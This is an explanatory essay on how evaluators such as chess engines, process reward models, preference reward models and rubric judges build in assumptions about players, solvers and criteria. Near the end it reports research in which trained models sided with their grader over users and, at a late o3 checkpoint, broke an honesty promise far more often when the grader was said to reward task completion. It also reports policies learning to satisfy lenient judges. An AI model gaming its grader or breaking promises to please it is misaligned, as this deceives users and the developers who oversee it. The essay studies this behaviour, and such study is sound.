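A score of +1.00 describes how Stockfish would do from the position. A human player can use it to compare moves, provided they can find the follow-up, but it doesn't measure their own chance of winning or how hard the winning moves are to find. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the real chance of winning depends on the opponent and the time control, and a player can win from a negative score if the opponent is weak.

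### Telling Leela who is playing

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, lets users change the assumed players. Its network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes settings that rescale these chances for a given Elo rating and rating difference between the players. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64%. The ratings refer to fast games, and the paper suggests adjusting them by 50 points for each doubling of thinking time in slower games.

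*Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* tries this on a single game. Setting both players' ratings to 2800 lowers the chance of a draw, since even top grandmasters make more mistakes than Leela. Lowering White's rating to 2700 then raises Black's winning chances.

The correction is limited because it doesn't weaken the search. Leela's evaluation still includes combinations that players of the chosen rating would miss. The rescaling also starts from the network's three probabilities, so two positions with the same probabilities get the same correction even if one is much harder for a human to play.

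These settings matter most when Leela starts a piece down. Against an equal opponent, it would be losing whatever it played, and an evaluator that rates every move as lost is little help in choosing one. Leela Chess Zero's *play with knight odds against lc0 on lichess* (2023) therefore introduced a version that assumed a rating of 3300 for Leela and 2800 for every human opponent.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which strong club players and masters started with an extra rook against Leela. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed. Between equal engines, an extra rook is far more than enough to win. The humans won 5 games, drew 8 and lost 18, a score of 29%. None of them won with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess using Stockfish, and some lost with 90–92%.

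An explicit setting can also be wrong. According to the report, Leela treats its opponents as strong enough to score 50%, so it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept. The report gives this as the reason Leela performed better against stronger players. But in Jerusalem, Leela drew 5 of 17 games against players rated 2150 or higher and 3 of 14 against the rest. This doesn't fit the explanation, though there were too few games to refute it.

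### Reasoning steps and the model that finishes them

Language models usually solve mathematics problems in written steps. A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step instead of only the finished answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the term is used both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that estimate the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. A PRM of the second kind is a value function, and it assumes a particular solver, the language model that writes the remaining steps.

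Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe how the usual training labels are made. They took about 500,000 problems with known answers, had models from Alibaba's Qwen family write several solutions to each, and split the solutions into steps. A Qwen model then completed the solution eight times from each step. A step's "soft" label is the fraction of completions that reached the right answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if any of them did and 0 otherwise.

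Suppose a step turns a counting problem into a compact equation that is difficult to solve. A strong solver reaches the correct answer from there 90% of the time and a weak solver 30% of the time, so the step's value is 0.9 for the strong solver and 0.3 for the weak one. Another step splits the problem into many easy cases, and its value is 0.8 for the strong solver and 0.6 for the weak one. A PRM trained on the strong solver's completions scores the equation step higher. If the weak solver uses those scores to choose its step, its chance of success is 30% instead of 60%.

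Hard labels hide most of this difference. With eight completions, even the weak solver reaches the right answer at least once 94% of the time, so the equation almost always gets a 1. But hard labels can also mark wrong steps as correct. If a model recovers from a wrong step only 10% of the time, that step still has a 57% chance of getting a 1.

The wrong solver also leads to the wrong amount of effort. A common way to use extra computing time is to sample several solutions and keep the one the PRM scores highest. For a 99% chance that at least one is correct, the number of samples needed is

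n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up, where p is the chance that a single solution succeeds. At p = 0.9 this is 2, and at p = 0.3 it is 13. A weak solver that gets only the strong solver's 2 samples has a 51% chance of producing a correct solution.

### How far PRM scores transfer

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *Know What You Don't Know*, using a leading open PRM and six solvers. They used the PRM's score for each question to set the number of samples, up to 64. The table gives results for four of the solvers on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

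| Solver | Accuracy with 64 samples | Samples set by the original PRM | Accuracy | Samples set after calibration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 1.04 | 22.8% | 40.8 | 46.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 1.04 | 46.7% | 23.2 | 62.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.4% | 1.04 | 79.9% | 15.0 | 83.7% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 1.04 | 75.7% | 20.1 | 85.7% |

The original PRM gave every solver the same budget because it set the budget from the question alone. To correct this, Park and colleagues had each solver complete partial solutions many times, then trained the PRM's last layer to predict the success rates, including a cautious low estimate. The calibrated budgets also come from the question alone, so they can differ between solvers only if each solver has its own calibrated copy of the PRM. Each copy still assumes one fixed solver, but that is now the solver whose budget is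 being set.

Before calibration, the average gap between predicted and actual success on MATH500 was 28 percentage points for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Park and colleagues conclude that PRMs overestimate weak solvers most. But on harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Qwen-7B, the most successful of the six solvers, had the largest average gap, at 51 points, and Llama-3.2-1B had the smallest, at 24. One possible reason is that a better solver's failed attempts look more convincing.

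Rescaling the scores doesn't fix the problem, because it turns every 0.9 into the same new number and so can't separate the steps a weak solver can finish from those it can't. Park and colleagues found that standard rescaling methods often helped with weak solvers but typically failed on the AIME problems. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also reports limited benefits in tests with a PRM that handles images.

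PRMs can help solvers they never trained on, because choosing the best of several answers requires only a good ranking. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter PRM could guide a 72-billion-parameter solver, although the best way to use computing time depended on the solver, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem. *HumblePRM* (2026) used small reward models based on Qwen, without changing them, to train Google's larger Gemma 4 E4B to hold back when an image is ambiguous. Gemma's score on ambiguous images rose from 58.97% to 63.59%, but fell to 55.42% when it was trained instead with a reward model that scored only whole answers.

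A more direct solution is to make the solver an input. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives its evaluator a new question and a record of 256 questions that a solver has tried, marked right or wrong. The evaluator then predicts the solver's chance of answering the new question correctly. Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared it with an ordinary value model that they kept retraining as the solver improved. Both models had to predict which of two versions of a solver would do better on the same question, and neither had seen the test questions in training. *V0* was right 80–90% of the time and the ordinary model 30–51%.

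An evaluator could do well on that test by learning only which solvers are strong overall. Zhang, Yao and colleagues therefore also checked whether *V0* could tell which questions a given solver would get right. Given one question the solver usually answered correctly and one it usually didn't, *V0* ranked them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 51–56% for the ordinary model. This modest advantage applies only to whole questions, since *V0* does not score the steps of a solution. A follow-up, *V0.5* (2026), uses these predictions during training, when the solver is constantly changing. *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026) points out that fixed difficulty labels also go out of date during training, because a question that is out of reach early on may be solvable later.

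### Values that assume perfect play

The optimal value of a position is its value if every remaining choice is the best possible one. It depends on the rules, but not on anyone's strength or habits. Some training methods approach it. In a small task, a program can store a separate value for every action in every state and update it using the estimated value of the best next action, rather than the one the agent took. If the program keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate suitably, its values converge on the optimal ones. Chess programmers have completely solved endgames with few pieces and stored the results in tablebases. When Stockfish finds a forced route into a won tablebase position, it shows a score close to 200, and that win doesn't depend on how well the opponent defends.

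Larger games have no such guarantee. According to Wu and colleagues, AlphaGo's developers approximated the optimal value with the value under their self-play policy. The approximation improves as the players do, but only in positions they reach and play well. In chess, the optimal value of a position can only be a win, a draw or a loss. A 50% chance of winning at +1.00 therefore can't be the optimal value of any single position, though it could be an average over positions if half of them are truly won.

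Even a correct optimal value can mislead someone who makes mistakes. Suppose one move wins by force, but only if the player then finds 25 difficult moves, and any slip loses. Another move leads to a simple draw. The optimal values are 1 and 0.5, so a perfect evaluator recommends the first move. A player who finds each difficult move 95% of the time will find all 25 only 28% of the time, and should take the draw. The winning attempt is the better choice only for someone who finds each move at least 97.3% of the time. In Jerusalem, a computer crash ended one game in a position that was a draw with best play. The game was recorded as a draw, although according to Leela Chess Zero's report, the human would probably have lost.

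The optimal value is almost useless for judging reasoning steps. A perfect solver would reach the right answer from any step, even a wrong one, by noticing the mistake and starting again, so every step in a solvable problem would be worth 1. A PRM must therefore either estimate the value for an imperfect solver or predict something else, such as whether the step is correct. These targets can disagree. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a logically correct step doesn't necessarily make a correct answer more likely.

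Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. A PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples scored 56.5 out of 100, and one trained on 860,000 samples labelled by completions scored 40.1. They attribute the difference to the completing model, which can reach right answers from wrong steps and wrong answers from right ones. They then kept only the samples on which the completions and a language-model judge agreed about where the mistake was, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on these samples was much better at finding mistakes.

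The order reversed when the PRMs picked the best of eight answers. The PRM trained on completion labels averaged 65.9% and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. The difference is small, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues distrust this test because it gives credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning. The test also favoured the completion labels because the solver that wrote the eight answers came from the same Qwen family as the models that produced those labels.

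## Reward models and the grading criteria built into them

A process reward model may encode assumptions about a particular solver, while a reward model that scores whole answers encodes the tastes of particular judges and the instructions they followed.

The most common design learns from the judges' choices between two answers to the same prompt, using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A to B is

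P = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

If the two options in a pair have equal scores, the network gives each a 50% probability of being the judge's choice. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The training loss for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave to the option the judge chose.

### Scores with no common zero

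Suppose someone adds a number b(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, with a different number for each prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so b(x) cancels:

[r(x, A) + b(x)] − [r(x, B) + b(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Every predicted probability stays the same, and so does the loss. The table shows two reward models that fit the same judgements equally well.

| Prompt | Answer | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
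|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problem | preferred | 2 | 2 |
| Arithmetic problem | rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Request for a poem | preferred | 1 | 6 |
| Request for a poem | rejected | −1 | 4 |

Model 1 scores the good arithmetic answer above both poems, while model 2 scores even the rejected poem above it. This difference is harmless when a program picks the best of several answers to one prompt. But a developer who discards every answer scoring below 3 would keep nothing with model 1 and both poems with model 2. A model's average score on a test set can also rise because the mix of prompts changed, even if the answers are no better.

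A real network shares its weights across prompts, so its offsets aren't completely arbitrary, but the judges' choices don't determine them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a separate calibration step before treating a score as the probability that an answer is correct.

A common convention is to make the scores sum to zero, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does for a single pool of items. Applying this to each prompt separately would give every prompt the same average score, even if all the answers to one prompt were bad. Comparing answers to different prompts would be more informative, because a constant added to all of one prompt's scores would no longer cancel out. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons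 to a single prompt.

The unit of the reward score has a definite meaning, unlike its zero. If 90% of judges prefer A, the gap between the scores should be 2.2, and if 60% do, it should be 0.4. The gap measures how consistently the judges chose, which can differ from how much better the answer is. A typing error that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious mistake that only experts catch. Training also builds the mix of judges into the reward model as a constant. If 70% of them prefer the shorter of two answers, the model learns a gap of 0.85 in favour of the shorter one, which has the wrong sign for an audience where 70% prefer the longer one.

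### Fixed criteria and ordinary biases

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything* that most preference datasets record which answer won but not why, and that many public ones don't document the annotators' criteria. A reward model trained on such data can learn a fixed criterion, which makes its scores wrong only for someone who wants a different standard from the one behind the data, or an ordinary bias, which makes them wrong by the original standard too.

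**Annotator instructions.** Developers often use language models as annotators, which makes it easier to measure the effect of instructions. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, with an expert-written rubric, or list of grading criteria, for each prompt. DeepSeek-v3.2 agreed with the human preference on 38.8% of pairs without the rubric and 84.9% with it, so the rubric changed at least 46% of its verdicts. A reward model trained on either set of verdicts would learn the standard behind them as a fixed criterion. The benchmark probably exaggerates the effect, because it favours difficult pairs, including many in which the rejected answer is longer or better formatted.

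On the safety pairs in *RubricBench*, Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the human preference 25.3% of the time when it wrote its own rubric and 91.3% when it used the expert rubric, which specified when to refuse. InternLM2-Reward, a conventional reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, scored 30.0%. Gemini-3-Flash with its own rubric and InternLM2-Reward both scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that each applied a fixed criterion that differed from the annotators'. But there were only about 80 safety pairs, and the way they were selected could also have pushed the scores below 50%.

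Even a written rubric can leave out how much each criterion counts. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example in which one answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and the other answer wins by the same margin under a different set. A judge that picks a winner without being told the weights applies its own. If one answer is safer and the other more concise, either verdict is consistent with the rubric, so the judge's preference between safety and brevity is a fixed criterion. That preference can go unnoticed if the judge usually agrees with people.

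The clearest evidence on length and format is of an ordinary bias. RM-Bench tests reward models on pairs of correct and wrong answers. In easy pairs, the correct answer also has the more elaborate presentation. In hard pairs, the correct answer is concise and the wrong one is detailed and well formatted. In results collected by Yu, Zeng and colleagues, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in 89.3% of easy pairs and 52.6% of hard ones. Another, based on Mistral-7B, fell from 87.1% to 35.3%. A preference for detail could be a legitimate criterion, but few annotators would have wanted it to outweigh correctness.

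Correcting for length can introduce the opposite assumption. RewardBench, an older test, was designed so that the preferred answers were no longer than the rejected ones. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this reversed the link between length and quality instead of removing it, so an evaluator could score higher by favouring short answers.

**The date of the data.** A reward model trained on preferences from 2024 might still favour answers that were up to date then, but there seems to be no published measurement that isolates this effect. The closest evidence comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which used 14,882 judge calls to study what happens when a developer replaces one judge model with another. The new judge could shift all the scores, rank the answers differently or fail to tell them apart, and newer judges were not consistently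 harsher or more lenient. Recalibration is enough if all the scores have shifted by the same amount, but no single conversion formula can restore the old order once answers have changed places. The intended standard stayed the same, so these changes are closer to ordinary biases of particular judges than to a criterion that went out of date.

### Supplying the criterion in words

A conventional reward model can't suit both a customer-service team that wants the shorter of two answers and a research team that wants the more detailed one. RewardAnything, introduced in the paper of the same name, is a rule-conditioned evaluator, meaning that it takes the criterion as an extra input, written as a principle in ordinary language, and was trained on several such principles.

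Yu, Zeng and colleagues wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. One favours clear, concise language without jargon, and another favours detailed answers with examples. They used 150 for training and the other 50 for testing. Their model, based on the open language model Qwen3-8B, reads a principle, a prompt and a list of answers, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers.

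It was trained on about 4,000 such lists using a form of reinforcement learning. Accuracy made up 85% of the reward and correct formatting 15%. The accuracy part penalizes some ranking errors more than others. For example, if the true scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two answers is penalized more than swapping the last two.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues built the RABench test using prompts from RewardBench. They had ten language models answer each prompt with a given principle to follow. Four language models then scored and ranked the answers, and an algorithm searched for the longest ranking in which at least three of the four supported every pairwise order. Two people checked each ranking, and it stayed in the test only if both accepted it. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

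The table shows the percentage of pairs each evaluator ordered correctly on RABench and its overall accuracy on RM-Bench, which always uses the same standard.

| Evaluator | RM-Bench | RABench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6 | 63.0 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 72.0 | 64.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training as an evaluator | 75.0 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 72.8 |
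| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.4 | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything | 86.4 | 81.9 |

The first three are conventional reward models. Skywork trails GPT-4.1 by 5 points on RM-Bench and by nearly 20 on RABench. The change is larger on the safety prompts, where Skywork's accuracy falls from 96.0% on RM-Bench to 67.6% on RABench, while GPT-4.1's falls only from 93.1% to 83.8%. The two tests use different answers, so the comparison isn't exact, but a fixed criterion would explain why Skywork's accuracy falls so much more.

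RewardAnything almost matches GPT-4.1 on RABench. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage, since it, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the four models that produced the reference rankings.

When Yu, Zeng and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, RewardAnything's accuracy fell to 67.4%. The principles help, but an evaluator that never sees them can still order two thirds of the pairs correctly. This is probably because RABench generates new answers for each principle. All ten models that wrote the answers were trying to follow the principle, so the more capable ones probably wrote better answers by most standards. Ranking one fixed set of answers under opposing principles would be a stricter test, because an evaluator that ignored the principle could be right only half the time.

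RewardAnything's accuracy also depended on how it was trained. Ordinary supervised training on the same data gave 62.3% accuracy, less than Qwen3-8B achieved with no extra training. Preventing the finished model from writing out its reasoning reduced its accuracy to 73.9%.

On RM-Bench, Yu, Zeng and colleagues supplied a principle that ranked factual accuracy above length and style. RewardAnything chose correctly in 84.4% of the hard pairs, and Qwen3-8B before training did so in 74.4%. A written criterion can therefore help with both ordinary biases and fixed criteria, if the evaluator follows it.

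### Judges that only partly follow the criteria

Several later studies found that some judges don't reliably follow the criteria they are given. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the grading criterion for 1,000 health conversations without changing the answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for those by LLaMA.

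Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, because an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". But the judge also did poorly when the criterion stayed the same and the answer changed. It gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 pairs in which one answer was written to satisfy the criterion and the other to violate it. The judge is a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current judges.

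The more capable judges in *RubricBench* followed the expert rubrics much better. With those rubrics, GPT-5.1 agreed with the human preference on 82.9% of pairs, Gemini-3-Pro on 82.5% and Qwen3.5-Plus on 84.2%. With their own rubrics, they agreed on between 54.6% and 60.4%.

Some of the remaining errors came from judges that treated a requirement as optional. In one case, the rubric required the name of a real NFL quarterback. The judge noted that neither answer met this requirement, then chose the one that met more of the other requirements. In another case, both answers satisfied the whole rubric, and the judge broke the tie with a criterion that was not in the rubric.

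Judges can also follow scoring conventions that the rubric overrides. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on grading scales but kept the description of each level, so that a low number could mean a good answer. After conversion back to the original scale, the scores differed from those given with the original numbering by more than the scores from two identical runs differed from each other. The judges had apparently still associated high numbers with good answers to some extent.

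*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria it grades at the same time, even though the answer being graded stays the same.

Judges may notice one kind of violation and miss another. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges with small edits that should change the verdict. All seven were more sensitive to edits that broadened a claim than to edits that made it more certain. Such a judge, applying the criterion "does not overstate the evidence", would be more likely to object when "helps adults" becomes "helps everyone" than when "may help" becomes "will help".

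### Adding up the points

Even if a judge marks every criterion correctly, someone has to decide how to combine the marks, usually with a weighted sum. Suppose an answer to an emergency question earns one point for telling the user to call an ambulance and one for each of nine minor suggestions. An answer that mentions the ambulance and makes four suggestions scores 5, while one that omits the ambulance and makes seven suggestions scores 7. Each criterion is reasonable, but adding the points this way builds in the assumption that minor advice can make up for not telling the user to call an ambulance.

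*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) measured the effect of this assumption. It trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions and graded the answers with checklists that typically had 20 to 30 items. A judge model, Doubao-mini, marked each item as met or unmet, and the reward was a weighted sum.

The study then evaluated the answers with two sets of criteria from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. The coverage score uses detailed criteria written for each conversation, much like the training checklists. The appropriateness score uses criteria that physicians wrote and agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. None of these physician-written criteria appeared in training.

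With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, coverage rose 5.5 points, from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell 28.1 points, from 54.1 to 26.0. With Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, coverage rose 17.7 points and appropriateness fell 8.2. Each score moved in the same direction under both judges, but by very different amounts.

After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in a long text.

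The incentive to name checklist items was measurable before training. Editing the untrained model's answers to name an extra checklist item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

To test whether the sum was responsible, the study trained more models that combined the same criteria in other ways. It also kept the sum and changed the length limit or the weights.

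| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical items count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups of items that must all be met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Shortening the answers or giving critical items more weight made little difference. Combining the same items in a way other than summing them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so summing explains part of the loss in medicine. None of the alternatives brought the model back to its starting level.

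In a separate test of other subjects with broader criteria, training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

Another way to combine criteria is to make some of them mandatory. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides criteria into essential and additional ones and sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. This prevents extra details from compensating for a serious failure, but someone still has to decide which criteria are essential.

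### The judge as a background constant

Written criteria don't remove the judge's biases either. In the September study, for 27.5% of the untrained model's results on the physicians' criteria, Doubao-lite accepted the result and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected it. After training on the weighted sum, this share rose to between 44% and 46%. The model had apparently learned to write answers that the Doubao family accepts too easily. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an imperfect reference, but its agreement with physicians was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, close to the average physician's 0.65.

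*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether judges give credit for missing content. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and used a language model to delete the content needed to meet it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only generic statements were deleted, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively, so the judges did respond to the missing content, but far too weakly.

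Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B with each of these judges and had three stronger models evaluate the results, counting a criterion as met only if all three agreed. The training reward rose while the stronger judges' scores fell.

### What the trained policy inherits

A language model trained on these rewards normally answers users without using the reward model, because its probabilities have already shifted towards answers that scored well. Several of these studies used GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Subtracting the group's average removes any amount added to the reward of every answer to a prompt, but it doesn't change how the answers rank against each other.

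A single judging error can therefore change what the model learns. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, for an average of 0.65. Training makes the third answer more likely because its reward is above average. But if 0.2 of that reward was for an action the model never took, the correct reward is 0.5 and the correct average is 0.6, so training should have made the answer less likely.

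Supplying the criteria in words doesn't prevent this inheritance. Yu, Zeng and colleagues used RewardAnything to train Qwen3-8B with a single safety principle, which was to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and avoid rejecting safe requests. If a developer later rewrites the principle, RewardAnything can apply the new version immediately, but the trained Qwen3-8B will keep its old behaviour until someone changes its instructions or retrains it.

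Besides habits, a policy may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, the policy behaves just like one that tries to help them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a July study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell whether a model is following its grader's preferences or its users'. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped those preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader likes, the model is following the grader.

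The documents had to describe opposing preferences because a model that learned only what the grader likes might reasonably infer that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints (saved versions) from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, developers and a fictional EU law. The results changed much less over training when the conflict was between two of those other parties. The strength of the trend varied between tests.

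In another test, with higher stakes than coding style, the model could complete a task by breaking its promise to be honest. The documents described either a grader that rewards task completion and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
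| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. It is more informative than either rate alone, because training on so much text about honesty may have made the models more honest in both conditions. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate.

Training that directly rewards cheating can have a similar effect. On coding-style tests, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted by an average of 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference. A version trained to exploit flaws in its tests shifted by 86 points.

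The late o3 checkpoint almost always kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a fixed habit of finishing tasks by any means can't explain its behaviour. Training seems to have made the model follow the grader's preferences more consistently. Correcting the grading criteria could improve such a model's behaviour wherever it expects to be graded, but would not determine how it behaves when it believes there is no grader.

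## Ways to keep the rules separate from the evaluation

The surest way to handle a new rule is to train a new network for it, as AlphaZero's developers did for each chess variant, but each further rule then takes as much training as the first. Three kinds of design need less training. An evaluator can predict what will happen and leave the scoring to a separate formula, give a separate answer for each rule, or receive the rule as an input.

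### Predicting outcomes and scoring them afterwards

Most chess tournaments award 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw, but some award 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw. An evaluator can predict the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and a separate line of code can turn them into an expected score.

| Position | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score with 1, ½, 0 | Expected score with 3, 1, 0 |
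|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 1.56 |

The usual scoring favours A and the other system favours B. The two positions are equal when a win is worth 2.5 draws. An evaluator trained to output only the usual expected score would give 0.60 for A and 0.57 for B, which can't be converted to the other system. A's 0.60 could also come from 60% wins and no draws, which would be worth 1.80 points under the other system instead of 1.50.

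Leela Chess Zero's network predicts these three chances, and its search has a setting for the value of a draw. If a player has to win the last round of a tournament, an operator can set draws to count as losses. The program would then prefer B, 0.42 to 0.30, without retraining.

Backgammon programs have used this design for decades. A plain win earns 1 point, a gammon (a win before the opponent has removed any pieces) earns 2, and a rarer result called a backgammon earns 3. The network in the open-source program GNU Backgammon predicts the chance of each result. In a match to a fixed number of points, the program looks up each resulting match score in a table of match-winning chances. The example below leaves out backgammons and the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes.

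| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wins, gammon wins | 45%, 10% | 30%, 22% |
| Plain losses, gammon losses | 35%, 10% | 34%, 14% |
| Average points per game | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Chance of winning the match, if both players need 1 point | 55% | 52% |
| Chance of winning the match, if the player needs 2 points and the opponent needs 1 | 32.5% | 37% |

In the last row, a gammon wins the match and a plain win leads to an even deciding game. The same predictions favour A at one match score and B at another.

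In Go, the outcome to predict is the final margin. If an evaluator gives a probability for each lead Black might finish with on the board, Black's chance of winning at a komi of k is the total probability of the leads above k. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, predicts the probability of each final margin and the final owner of each point on the board.

KataGo's search also gives a bonus for winning by more. For a final margin x on a board of width B, the bonus is

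c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / B)

where x₀ is the margin the network expects at the start of the search and c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 0.5, x₀ = 0 and a 19 × 19 board, a half-point win is worth 1.01 in total and a 10-point win 1.15. Wu lowered c from 0.5 to 0.3 during training and used 0.25 in test matches. Since the bonus is outside the network, changing c takes effect at once.

### Successor features

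The same idea works for tasks that pay rewards along the way. A developer lists the features of each step that could matter, such as the payoff collected, the energy used or the number of moves. The evaluator then learns ψ, the expected discounted total of each feature from a given state. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, the value is

V = ψ · w

The totals in ψ are called successor features. At the fork in the first section, the features are payoff and steps, and their weights are 1 and −c, where c is the step cost. The near goal has ψ = (4, 2) and the far goal has ψ = (10, 8). At a step cost of 1.5, their correct values are 4 − 3 = 1 and 10 − 12 = −2. A value function that outputs a single number and was trained at a step cost of 0.25 could not provide these values. An evaluator with a separate ordinary value function for each part of the reward has the same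 advantage as successor features, because its user can reweight the parts before adding them.

This works only for changes in the weights of features the developer thought to include. If lava becomes harmful and no feature counts steps on lava, no choice of weights can express the new penalty. The dynamics and the discount also remain fixed inside ψ.

### The old payoff still shapes the predictions

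Changing the payoff formula does not change the play that produced the predicted outcomes. Suppose a player in position A can either take a draw or gamble, with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. Under the usual scoring, the gamble is worth 0.4 and the draw 0.5, so the player takes the draw. With 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, the gamble is worth 1.2 and the draw 1, so the player should gamble, but the predicted outcome is still a draw.

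If every draw from A offers this gamble and no draw from B does, A should produce 54% wins under the new scoring, for an expected score of 1.62, compared with 1.56 for B. The evaluator still predicts 60% draws from A because the players in its training games were right to accept them, so it gives A only 1.50 and wrongly ranks it below B.

Successor features have the same limit. If we add a square one step before the fork, with a side exit one step away that pays nothing, an agent trained at a step cost of 0.25 learns to go to the far goal. From the new square, it therefore predicts a payoff of 10 and 9 steps if it heads for the fork. At a step cost of 1.5, the agent values that route at 10 − 13.5 = −3.5 and the exit at −1.5, so it takes the exit. Going through the fork to the near goal would be better, at 4 − 4.5 = −0.5.

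*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto et al., 2017) reduces this problem by storing successor features for several policies. The agent evaluates each action under every stored policy with the new weights and takes the action with the highest value. If one stored policy goes to the near goal, the agent finds the −0.5 and turns towards the fork. With accurate successor features, this method does at least as well as any of the stored policies, but it may miss a better policy outside the stored set.

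### One output for each komi

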